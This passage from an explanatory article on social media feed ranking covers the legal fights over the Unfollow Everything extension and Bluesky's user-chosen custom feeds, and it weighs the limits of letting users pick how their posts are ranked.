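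Operators can also forbid outside software that changes a user's feed. In 2021 Facebook permanently closed the account of Louis Barclay, a British developer, and threatened him with legal action after he released Unfollow Everything. The extension emptied a person's News Feed by unfollowing every friend and page at once. The American researcher Ethan Zuckerman wanted to build a new version and sued Meta in 2024 for a ruling that he could do so lawfully. A judge dismissed the case that November because the tool did not yet exist, without deciding whether it would be lawful. The DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but it does not require them to accept a ranking by someone else.

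### Services that let users choose the ranking

A platform can remove these obstacles by letting outsiders rank its posts, as the social network Bluesky has done since 2023. Anyone can create a feed by running a program that reads the network's public posts and selects some of them by any rule they choose. When a user opens that feed, Bluesky gets a list of posts from the program, then fetches and displays them. Users can keep several feeds, put any of them first, and drop those they no longer want.

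Unlike an extension, the program can choose from all public posts, not just those left by an earlier filter. A feed for guitar students could search the whole network for lessons and ignore how many likes they got.

The guitar student would still seldom write the formula herself. The feed's author sets its objective and so becomes a small operator, who may choose badly, stop maintaining the program or start to chase popularity. But refusing a ranking is easier on Bluesky, because she can leave it without leaving her friends, as she would have to on Instagram. Authors who want an audience therefore have a reason to listen to users even without a regulator, although an author who counts only how many people use a feed will be relying on another proxy.

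Letting users choose their feeds does less to change what creators post, since creators will go on writing for whichever feed most people use. Bluesky is also much smaller than Instagram or TikTok. A user whose friends are all on Instagram would have to persuade them to move to Bluesky, and Instagram has no duty to offer her the same choice.
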